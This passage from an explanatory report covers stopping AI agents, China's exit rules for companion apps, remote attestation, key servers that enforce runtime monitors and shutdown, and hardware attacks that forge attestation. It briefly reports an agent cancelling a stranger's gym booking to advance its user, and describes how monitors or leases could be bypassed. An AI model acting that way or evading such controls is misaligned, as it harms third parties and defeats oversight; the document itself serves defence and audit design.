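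A user can end the process without the model's cooperation, but only if they can reach the computer. OpenClaw can also start commands in the background, and these may keep running after the main program ends, so Yue's decision to kill everything was sound.

Revoking credentials leaves the agent running, but it may be the fastest option for someone away from the computer. Many email providers let account holders revoke an app's access on a web page that also works from a phone. The user has to do this for every service the agent can use.

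Speed matters with all three. If an agent deletes two emails a second, a three-minute delay costs 360 emails.

Some of an agent's work can outlast each kind of stop:

| What survives | Why | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued actions | The agent has already handed them to another program or service | End that program, or cancel them with the service |
| Scheduled jobs | A separate timer starts them later | Delete the schedule |
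| Sub-agents (helpers that the agent has started) | They may run as separate processes or on other machines | End each one, and revoke any credentials they share |
| Messages already sent | They have left the user's control | Recall them if the service allows it, or send a correction |

It is easy to overlook that closing an app can postpone its scheduled jobs without canceling them. Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork, its desktop agent, in February 2026. Willison reported that Cowork skipped any task that came due while the app was closed, then ran it automatically when the user reopened the app. This is convenient for a weekly report, but a user who closes the app to stop a harmful task may restart the task by reopening the app.

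Completed actions can also affect people who never used the agent. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent's report that it could cancel other people's reservations on a gym's booking site. It had tried this, according to the report, on the first person on the waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third. Stopping the agent afterward would not have restored that person's place. CSIRO's design includes a fallback that returns a system to its state before the AI's decision. This can work for an email in a trash folder, but not for one that someone else has read.

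### China's right to leave

Since 15 July 2026, Chinese law has required some AI services to give users a convenient way to leave. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the rules in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. An earlier draft, as Mayer Brown (2026) described it, mentioned buttons and keywords but not voice.

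The ban on continuing the conversation addresses a problem specific to companion apps, which can use their main function, conversation, to keep users from leaving, as when an app answers "goodbye" with a plea to stay. Other articles help users leave by requiring providers to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use and to let them copy or delete their chat records. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces an order to stop the service and a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are trivial for a large technology company, so the order to stop is the greater threat.

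The article does not define "promptly" or specify which keywords must work. The Legal Daily commentary *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026) argues that the rules need more detail. It proposes that the system respond as soon as a user expresses a wish to stop and put no emotional pressure on them to stay. It also proposes giving users separate controls over the functions that most affect emotional attachment.

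Article 19 gives users a way to end a session but doesn't require a feature to stay off after an update. The rules also exempt customer service, work assistants and similar tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they normally wouldn't cover an email agent. Guidelines on agents that Chinese ministries issued in May 2026 come closer to a lasting off switch. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told the Global Times, in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that under the guidelines users must keep the right to know about and veto an agent's decisions.

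### A switch that users can test

A dependable switch should be outside the app it controls, so that a fault in the app or an update to it can't disable the switch. For an agent on a home computer, the switch could be a small separate program that stops the agent and everything it has started when the user presses a button on their phone. The button should use a different connection from the agent's chat, because a backlog of messages on a shared connection could delay the stop command. For a built-in feature, a permission enforced by another company's operating system offers similar independence.

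The user's choice should also survive updates, restarts and new versions of the feature. It is safest to store the choice where the app can read it but not change it. Even then, an updated app could ignore the stored choice, so the user needs a way to see whether the feature is running.

That display should show what the system is doing, not what the user last selected. A toggle can show "off" while a background process continues. For an agent, the display should list running processes, scheduled jobs and the services it can still access. Early remote-control software often does this badly. When Willison tried a new feature for directing Anthropic's Claude Code from a phone, restarting the program on the computer produced unexplained errors instead of a notice that the session had ended. Someone who had restarted the program to stop an agent could not have told from the phone whether the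 agent had stopped.

Users can test an agent's stop button with a harmless task, such as creating a numbered file in an empty folder every ten seconds. They press stop, note the last number, and check the folder again after restarting the computer and reopening the app. If new files appear, the stop did not fully end the task. The test should run long enough to trigger compaction, when the agent summarizes its earlier context to free up space, since Yue's agent had behaved well on a small inbox.

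If the off switch depends on a model, one successful test is weak evidence that it works reliably. Even 30 independent successes in a row rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence. Ending a process is more predictable, so the user can learn more from a few tests.

A user can test the off switch for a built-in feature by turning the feature off, installing the next update, and then checking whether the setting is still off, how much storage the model files occupy, and which addresses the device contacts. A firewall that logs connections can show whether the device still contacts the AI server. If the app uses one address for everything, however, the log cannot show whether the company's server is still running the user's notes through a model.

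## How does remote attestation show which software is running?

A user can test an off switch on their own laptop, but not on a company's server. From outside, encrypted traffic looks the same whether the server runs the software its owner has published or a version that copies every message. Remote attestation gives the user evidence of which software the server is running. The server's hardware records what the server loads, signs the record, and sends it to someone who can compare it with what it should contain.

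### A register that software cannot rewind

As the server starts, each component hashes the next one before running it. The hash, or measurement, goes into a register, a small protected area of memory. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register, which means that the hardware replaces the old value as follows:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at a known value, usually all zeros, and returns to it only when the machine restarts. After three components with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, it contains:

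H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃)

SHA-256 values are too long to follow by eye, but a toy formula shows the same pattern. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. In this example, the approved software is a boot loader with measurement 12, an operating system with measurement 45, and a runtime monitor with measurement 31.

| What the server loads | After the first component | After the second | After the third |
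|---|---|---|---|
| The approved software | 12 | 32 | 61 |
| An altered operating system, with measurement 46 | 12 | 33 | 68 |
| The monitor before the operating system | 12 | 18 | 74 |
| No monitor | 12 | 32 | Stays at 32 |

A verifier that accepts only the value 61 rejects the other three servers. Changing the operating system changes the final value even when the monitor is the same, and so does loading approved components in the wrong order.

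The altered operating system cannot keep its measurement out of the register, because the boot loader recorded it before the system ran. The system could try to extend the register again until it held the expected value. This is easy in the toy version, since extending 68 with 70 gives 61, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with SHA-256.

The final value shows that something changed, but not what, so the server can also send a list of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation on that list, and if the result matches the signed value, the list is accurate.

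Unlike secure boot, measurement lets anything run and leaves the decision to whoever reads the record.

Some processors measure a whole virtual machine at once. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how the AMD processors that handle WhatsApp's AI features do this. The processor hashes the virtual machine's starting memory, which includes the core of the operating system and a set of start-up files. Those files contain the expected hash of the remaining system files, so a single signed hash covers everything.

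### Why the verifier sends a random number

The verifier then has to obtain the record in a form that the server's operator cannot fake:

1. The verifier sends the server a random number, called a nonce.
2. The hardware signs the nonce together with the recorded measurements, using a private key that the server's software cannot read.
3. The verifier follows the certificates for that key back to the chip's manufacturer.
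4. The verifier compares the measurements with those of approved software, and the returned nonce with the one it sent.

If every check passes, the verifier has evidence that a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) started with the approved software. Bicakci (2026) adds in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, the manufacturer and how current the list of approved measurements is.

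Leaving out the nonce can defeat remote attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of WhatsApp's system before its launch. At that stage, the server's signed report contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server, which every connecting phone would have accepted as genuine. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report, so an old report fails the check.

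The auditors also found that phones read the processor's security update level from a field that the firmware filled in, so outdated firmware under an attacker's control could have reported a newer version. Phones now read the level from a certificate that AMD signs, and reject any level below a minimum written into the app.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The RATS architecture (RFC 9334), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, provides common names for three roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with approved values and with the manufacturer's certificates, and produces a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a message. One program can have two roles, as when a phone checks a server's evidence and then decides whether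 to trust the server.

RATS also describes two ways for a result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester gets a signed result from a verifier and presents it to the relying party, as a traveller gets a passport from one government and shows it to another. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and has a verifier check it, as an employer might check a reference.

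Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both attestation models in a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that which attestation model it uses depends on the processor. In both cases, the customer runs a proxy, a small program that sits between its own software and Cohere's servers.

| | AMD processors: background check | Intel processors: passport |
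|---|---|---|
| Who sends the challenge | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority, an online service |
| Who checks the evidence | The customer's proxy, with an NVIDIA service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the proxy receives from the server | The evidence itself | A token that Intel has signed |
| How recent the check is | New each time the proxy fetches the server's encryption key | A token lasts a few minutes |
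| Whose verdict the customer has to accept | NVIDIA's, for the GPU | Intel's |

The AMD route requires trusting fewer outsiders, but the proxy needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements. It downloads the list from GitHub, a website for sharing code, and installs only correctly signed versions, so GitHub could delay an update but not forge one.

The proxy does less work on the Intel route because it only has to check a token. But the customer has to trust Intel's service and accept that a server could go wrong in the minutes before its token expires. Intel reduces the need for trust in the service by attesting the service itself. A customer can submit a token and get back evidence that unmodified software issued it.

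### What a consumer service needs besides

A valid report does not by itself protect a user's messages. An operator could run a genuine TEE alongside an ordinary server that passes each challenge to the TEE, returns the TEE's report, and then reads and records the messages itself.

To prevent this, the TEE creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It puts the public key, or a hash of it, in the report that the hardware signs. The user's device encrypts its messages with that public key. The ordinary server can still relay the report, but it cannot read the messages.

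The measurements must also cover everything that affects what the software does. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's servers loaded some settings after the hardware took its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code inside the TEE without changing the measurement. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain. The measurement also left out a description of the machine's hardware, which the operator supplies at start-up. Meta changed the start-up process so that tampering with this description changes the measurement.

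The auditors found 28 problems, including these two, and 8 of the 28 were serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and 4 partly, and chose not to fix 8 minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the TEE model was sound but that other companies would probably make similar mistakes.

A matching measurement also does not rule out that the company wrote a special version for one user. These services therefore publish each release in a transparency log, and the user's device should reject any release that is not in it. Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in groups until a single root hash remains. Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the log still contains all the earlier entries.

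Outsiders then need to know what a logged release does. If the company publishes the source code, they can read it, but they still have to confirm that the running program came from it. They can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler includes the time or reads files in a different order. Cohere says that its builds are open and reproducible. Trail of Bits rated WhatsApp's lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem because it hindered outside review. Meta has made progress, but the auditors wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility remained difficult.

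The evidence must also cover the GPU, because that is where a large model processes the message. Before launch, WhatsApp's model servers did not check the GPU's attestation, a flaw the auditors also rated as highly severe. According to Meta, the virtual machine now compares a signed report from the GPU with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ.

### Private Cloud Compute and its counterparts

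*Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run consumer AI features this way, and that TikTok published the code for a similar design in December 2025. The Apple, Google and Meta systems differ most in who can inspect the code and in what the user's device checks.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
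| Hardware | Apple's chips; in Google's data centres, Intel and NVIDIA processors with Google's Titan security chip | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Who can inspect the code | The public, from released binaries; researchers also get test access | Outside auditors; the public gets only hashes | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| What the user's device enforces | Software that Apple has approved | A key that Google gives to servers that pass its own check | AMD's signature, the nonce, minimum security updates and proof of logging |
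| Public record | A log of releases, and a ledger of the hardware in Google's data centres | A ledger of program hashes | A log that Cloudflare keeps |

Apple's system is the most open to inspection. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple released a detailed guide and a virtual research lab for the original version. For the version in Google's data centres, Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish every binary and to give researchers in its bounty programme access to live machines in a research mode.

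Apple has also added hardware checks there. An append-only ledger lists every machine in the service. If compromising a component could leak user data, its attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A signing key stolen from one vendor would then not be enough to pass off a fake machine as genuine.

Some of this was still planned in June 2026. Apple said the Google version would gradually move to the full set of protections during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up the machines, but Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026, before the expansion.

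Google does more of the checking itself. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google compares each server with internal reference values and gives a secret key to those that pass. The user's device communicates only with servers that can show they have this key, so it relies on Google to have approved the right software. Google publishes the hashes of its programs before they handle traffic, and Pixel owners can see in their network logs when a feature used the service.

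Google also gave outside auditors access to its source code. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, found two flaws that could have let someone take the service down, and a theoretical way to identify users from the timing of their requests. Google said it was fixing the flaws and that traffic from many users obscures the timing. In a November 2025 paper, Google acknowledged the threat of "undiscoverable modification" and promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases. Until then, outsiders cannot confirm that the servers run only the programs in the ledger.

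Of the checks the three companies document, the WhatsApp app's is the most thorough. AMD's root key, the minimum security updates and the log's public key are built into the app, so neither Meta's servers nor a network operator can supply different ones. The app rejects a server if any proof is missing, out of date or revoked. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, the same system now runs private conversations with Meta's assistant.

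The log and the access rules are weaker. Cloudflare's log does not use a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. It also logs hashes of the models and instructions, so outsiders can see that something changed but not what. If one of the WhatsApp models that classify inputs served as a runtime monitor, outsiders could learn that Meta had replaced it but not what it blocks.

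All three companies also write the software that does the checking on the user's device. An update could weaken the check, and the user would depend on researchers to notice.

### Checking the weights as well as the program

Model weights are hard to measure at start-up because the server loads them from disk later. A customer who pays for a particular open-weight model may therefore get an altered or heavily compressed version without knowing it. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts models in TEEs, has a method for attesting weights before the server reads them.

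Tinfoil downloads a specific version of the model and turns the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. The tree's root hash is 32 bytes long, however large the model is. Tinfoil puts this hash in the instructions that start the operating system. The hardware measures those instructions, so the attestation report covers the root hash.

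When the server loads the model, a part of the operating system called dm-verity checks every block the server reads. It hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs from the measured root hash, the read fails. The attestation therefore shows that the server cannot load any other weights from that disk. A signature check after download would be weaker because the operator could change the files after the check but before the server reads them.

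Each 4-kilobyte block in the tree holds 128 hashes, so a 140-gigabyte model, with about 34 million blocks, needs only four levels. The tree is about 1/127 the size of the model, which agrees with the 0.8% Tinfoil measured. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the model runs at full speed.

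For a public model, anyone can download the same version, compute the root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation report. With a private model, users can confirm only that they get the same weights every time. This would still settle the common complaint that a company has quietly changed its closed model.

### A receipt for one answer

The methods described so far show which software a machine runs, but they don't record the answers it gives. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe together, follows a wrong answer and complains. The company may deny that its model gave that answer, and an attestation report for the server will not resolve the dispute.

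*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record for each answer. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027 unless replaced.

After answering a request, the software in the TEE would sign a record of the model, the request and the response. The signature shows only that the software made these statements, so the draft specifies how far someone else can confirm each one:

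| Entry | How someone could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Hash the saved request and compare |
| Hash of the response | Hash the saved response and compare |
| Hash of the model | Compare it with a known hash of the model |
| Measurements of the machine | Compare them with a verified attestation report |
| Time of the answer | No independent check; the time comes from the software's own clock |
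| Version of the policy in force | No independent check; the operator chooses the label |

In the dispute about medicines, an auditor could hash the saved conversation and compare the results with the receipt. The auditor would also have to check that the receipt's signing key belongs to an attested machine, because otherwise the company, or anyone else with a key, could have signed it. The draft requires the TEE to create the signing key, include it in its attestation evidence, and use it only for receipts. Even a valid receipt is reliable only if the software hashed the text that the model actually processed.

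Consumer services could not adopt this version without changes. It defines measurements only for Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, while WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute use AMD processors. It doesn't cover GPUs, and each receipt describes a single request, so an agent that took 50 steps would leave 50 unconnected receipts. Cohere already includes an attestation certificate with every response, and its customers' software can check the certificate.

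Bicakci proposes a similar record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An agency may want to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the rules it had declared. The record links the score to the model, the scoring rules, the original application and the cleaned-up text that the model read. An auditor could compare the original application with the cleaned-up text to check whether the agency removed something important before scoring.

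### No approved monitor, no key

Attestation can also control whether a model runs at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes key-management services that release a decryption key only to a TEE with the right measurements. Its main concern is theft of user data or model weights. The same arrangement can enforce a runtime monitor and provide a shutdown mechanism:

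1. The developer stores the model's weights encrypted and gives a key server a list of approved measurements. Every entry on the list includes the approved monitor.
2. A machine starts up and asks for the key. The key server sends it a nonce.
3. The machine returns a signed report that contains its measurements and a public key it has just created.
4. If the report passes, the key server encrypts the weights' key with that public key, so that only this machine can read it.
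5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts answering requests.

In the toy example, the key server would accept only a register value of 61. An operator who left out the monitor would get 32 and receive no key. The operator could still start the machine but would have no usable model.

The approved software must contain both the monitor and the gate that sends every model answer through it, so that answers can't bypass the monitor. The measurements must also include the monitor's weights and its threshold for blocking. Otherwise, a monitor with its threshold set too high to block anything could pass the check.

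To shut the model down, the key server stops releasing keys. New machines then cannot start the model, and machines already running it cannot load it again after a restart. To stop those machines without waiting for a restart, the approved software should hold a lease and erase the key and the weights when the lease expires. The operator cannot remove this rule without changing the measurements. The lease needs a clock that the operator cannot set back, and Meta's servers already have one. Their AMD processors count elapsed time in a way the host cannot influence, and the virtual machine sets its clock from an authenticated time source when it starts.

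Parts of this are already in use. Tinfoil says customers who want to hide their weights from the company can encrypt them and give the key only to an attested machine. If Google stopped giving its secret key to servers, users' devices would refuse to connect to them. WhatsApp's revocation list, which names withdrawn software, is close to a lease. Meta publishes a new list every 3 hours, each with a Cloudflare signature that lasts 24 hours, and phones reject a server without a validly signed list. If Cloudflare stopped signing the lists, phones would reject every server within a day. By the earlier formula, a server that picked up every new list would keep working through an outage of just under 21 hours.

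Whoever controls the list of approved measurements can weaken the monitor or stop the service, so the quorum rules for shutdown keys apply here too. The arrangement also fails if anyone has an unencrypted copy of the weights, because they could run the model without asking for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may be enough to defeat the protection. For the most dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the developer never has direct access to them.

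## What does an attestation fail to prove, and what else can check it?

Suppose a company claims that its AI assistant runs safe software, and offers a valid attestation report as proof. The claim follows from the report only if five things are true:

1. The hardware is genuine, and nobody has broken it.
2. Nothing outside the measured code affects what the service does.
3. Someone competent has read that code.
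4. The user's device really checks the report, and refuses to connect if the check fails.
5. The code behaves well.

An attestation report is good evidence that a genuine chip signed the measurements. But anyone who stole the chip's signing key could produce the same signature, so the report cannot show that the chip hasn't been compromised. It identifies the measured code but doesn't show what else affects the service, whether anyone has read the code, or whether the code is any good. It also doesn't protect a user whose device skips the check.

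If each of the five independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

### A hash can identify a monitor that does nothing

In the toy example of a measured start-up, the approved monitor has a measurement of 31. Suppose its developer replaces it with a monitor that approves every answer and has a measurement of 52. Once the developer adds the new version to the list of approved software, every check passes. The checks give users strong evidence of which monitor is running, but they don't test whether it works.

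A monitor's hash is no guide to how the monitor behaves. Changing the blocking threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 produces an unrelated hash, although the monitor will make nearly the same decisions. The hash also stays the same when someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats the monitor.

An attested hash lets outsiders test a fixed version of the monitor. If they find that this version misses 5% of harmful requests, the finding applies to every server that attests to the same hash. Without attestation, a company could pass the test with one monitor and run another.

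### Breaking the hardware for under $1,000

The main trusted execution environments (TEEs) for servers are Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing does the same for GPUs. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken or bypassed these TEEs using cheap equipment and access to the machine's memory.

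BadRAM, a flaw from 2024, let an attacker overwrite a protected virtual machine's memory on AMD servers. AMD rated it medium severity in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. According to the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*, AMD issued firmware updates that check the memory when the processor starts. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had confirmed the fix.

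Intel and AMD have not fixed the vulnerabilities behind the later attacks. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham bypassed the BadRAM updates with Battering RAM, which uses a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary physical access, and that the attack leaves no trace. Another attack, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, put Intel's SGX attestation keys at risk.

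The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then attacked its successor, DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team took attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With these keys, they could sign reports for machines with no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, while running AI software without protection.

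*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest attack, which exploits the lack of a different guarantee, freshness. These processors can confirm that their memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so an attacker can make a protected machine keep using old data. On Intel TDX, that was enough to forge attestation reports.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a cost range for WireTap and Battering RAM together, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* gives the cost of DDRop.

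| Attack | Access and cost | Guarantee lost | Products affected | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical access, or in some cases high privileges on the host; cheap, off-the-shelf equipment | Integrity of protected memory | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief access to the motherboard; under €50 | Secrecy and integrity | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Out of scope; Intel points to an extra integrity mode on newer chips |
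| WireTap (2025) | Physical access; at most about $1,000, according to Keysight | Secrecy, including that of attestation keys | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Secrecy, and trust in attestation | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA's attestation indirectly | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
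| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software and brief physical access; under $200, according to SC Media | Freshness, and on Intel TDX trust in attestation | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP less severely | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |

Earlier research had estimated the cost of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. Reported times for TEE.fail range from three minutes, in a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the forum post.

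No software update can remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so an observer can learn from the repetition. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, dropping this variation let Intel raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, which large programs need. Intel has told them it cannot change the encryption on existing processors.

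Intel and AMD both say they never promised to resist physical attacks. Intel cites a paper it published in 2021, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD plans no fixes either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern Battering RAM. That is a fair reply to anyone who read the technical papers, but the companies that build on these chips have been less careful. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises their exaggerated promises.

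Some recent attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported that a team at ETH Zurich had found a way for a malicious cloud host to read and change protected memory on AMD servers and to forge attestation reports. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack with the same result. AMD's firmware for it dates from 12 August, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that server makers would not get the accompanying platform firmware until December, so some servers may stay exposed for months.

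A host's administrator could also run code inside protected virtual machines through a flaw called StackWarp, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD had released the main patches in 2025, before the researchers went public. A client that requires a minimum firmware version, as WhatsApp's does, can reject unpatched servers, but only if the reported version is accurate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting, by software alone, the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. An attestation from such a chip may therefore fail to prove that its firmware is up to date.

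### When the operator is the one to resist

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server, because the cloud company guards the building and the TEE protects the bank's data from software attacks. *TEE Anchor* argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, because someone has to install a device in each one.

An attestation gives much less assurance to someone who distrusts the company running an AI assistant, because that company, or its landlord, controls physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing products. Server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, but many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator.

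The harm from breaking a TEE depends on what it was protecting. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers and spreads requests evenly among them. An attacker who breaks one server reads about one request in 10,000. But every server holds the same model weights, so the same break can expose the whole model.

If a key server releases the key to the weights only to a machine with the approved monitor, an operator who forges a single report can get the key, decrypt the weights and then run the model without the monitor. Letting a lease expire won't stop the model, because the altered software doesn't enforce leases. Attestation is therefore weaker at controlling operators than at protecting users' messages, because an attacker has to keep breaking in to keep reading messages.

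Users can reduce the risk by accepting only particular machines. Intel suggests that platform owners show which certificates belong to machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services have begun to check a machine's location or list approved processors. Apple's ledger of the machines in Google's data centres should have a similar effect.

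A list like this keeps out an outsider who has a stolen key and their own server. If the operator writes the list, users still have to trust the operator. The list gives them more assurance when another organisation keeps it and inspects the machines.

### A login built into the approved software

Even if the hardware hasn't been compromised, the approved software may give the operator access. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tests several companies' attested AI services every day. In May 2026 it covered NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice, which mostly serve open-weight models.

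On 5 May, according to the registry, every model listed on RedPill under Phala, a hosting company, started from a development version of the operating system. That version allowed remote login, and a start-up script installed the operator's login key. The hardware measured the script correctly, so the attestation was accurate, and a client that checked the measurements against the published ones would have found a match. But the operator could log in afterwards and change what the machine did. Apple left remote login out of Private Cloud Compute for this reason.

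According to the registry, no check on the user's device can close this gap. The operator could have closed it simply by switching to the production version of the same operating system, which has no remote login, but had not done so.

In March and April 2026, NEAR AI changed its gateway, the server that receives requests, to check each model server's attestation before using that server. But nobody had filled in the list of approved software, so the gateway would accept any up-to-date machine with Intel TDX, whatever software it was running.

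The client program Hermes made up for this by keeping its own list of expected measurements. It also compares the model name the server returns with the one the user requested. On 5 May, this check revealed that the service had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B without telling the user. The check can catch careless substitution, but a dishonest operator could have the server return the expected name.

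Some clients check very little. Phala's verification software read tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures, so it would have accepted a forged token. The registry uses this software and acknowledges that its results inherit the flaw. Venice's published instructions for AI agents that connect to its service misnamed the encryption method and left out the standard verification steps.

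Only one of the registry's 22 entries passed all the automated checks that applied to it. That count makes the services look worse than they were, because several entries failed when a connection timed out or a model was no longer available. The registry's fuller reviews gave the higher rating to Tinfoil, and to NEAR AI for people who connect through Hermes. These results date from May 2026, and providers can change their software at any time.

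### Adding a test result to the hash

Neither genuine hardware nor a clean operating system shows that a model or monitor behaves well. For that, someone has to test it, and users have to know that the result belongs to the version they are using. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test itself inside a TEE:

1. An auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator.
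2. A TEE starts up and attests to its software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither gets to see the other's material.
3. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signed record that ties the score to the exact model and test.
4. When users connect, another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a record that links the prompt, the response, the model and its score.

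With H for a hash, the record published after the test is:

Sign(H(model), H(test code), H(test questions), score)

A code hash only identifies the model. This record also shows how that model did on a particular test, and it lets the auditor keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared this setup with the same model on an ordinary processor and with an uncompressed version on a GPU.

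| | Inside the TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first ratio matches their prices (5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2), but the second is the ordinary processor's price divided by the GPU's (2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7). By their prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as a GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

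The overhead matters little for a test that runs once. If 500 answers average 100 tokens each, the TEE needs about seven and a half hours and less than $3. It is too slow for a live chat service, where a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times.

The same method could test a monitor. An auditor could run a secret set of jailbreaks and harmless questions through a monitor with a given hash, then publish its miss rate and false positive rate. The public would no longer have to rely on the developer's account of what outside testers found, as it did with Fable 5.

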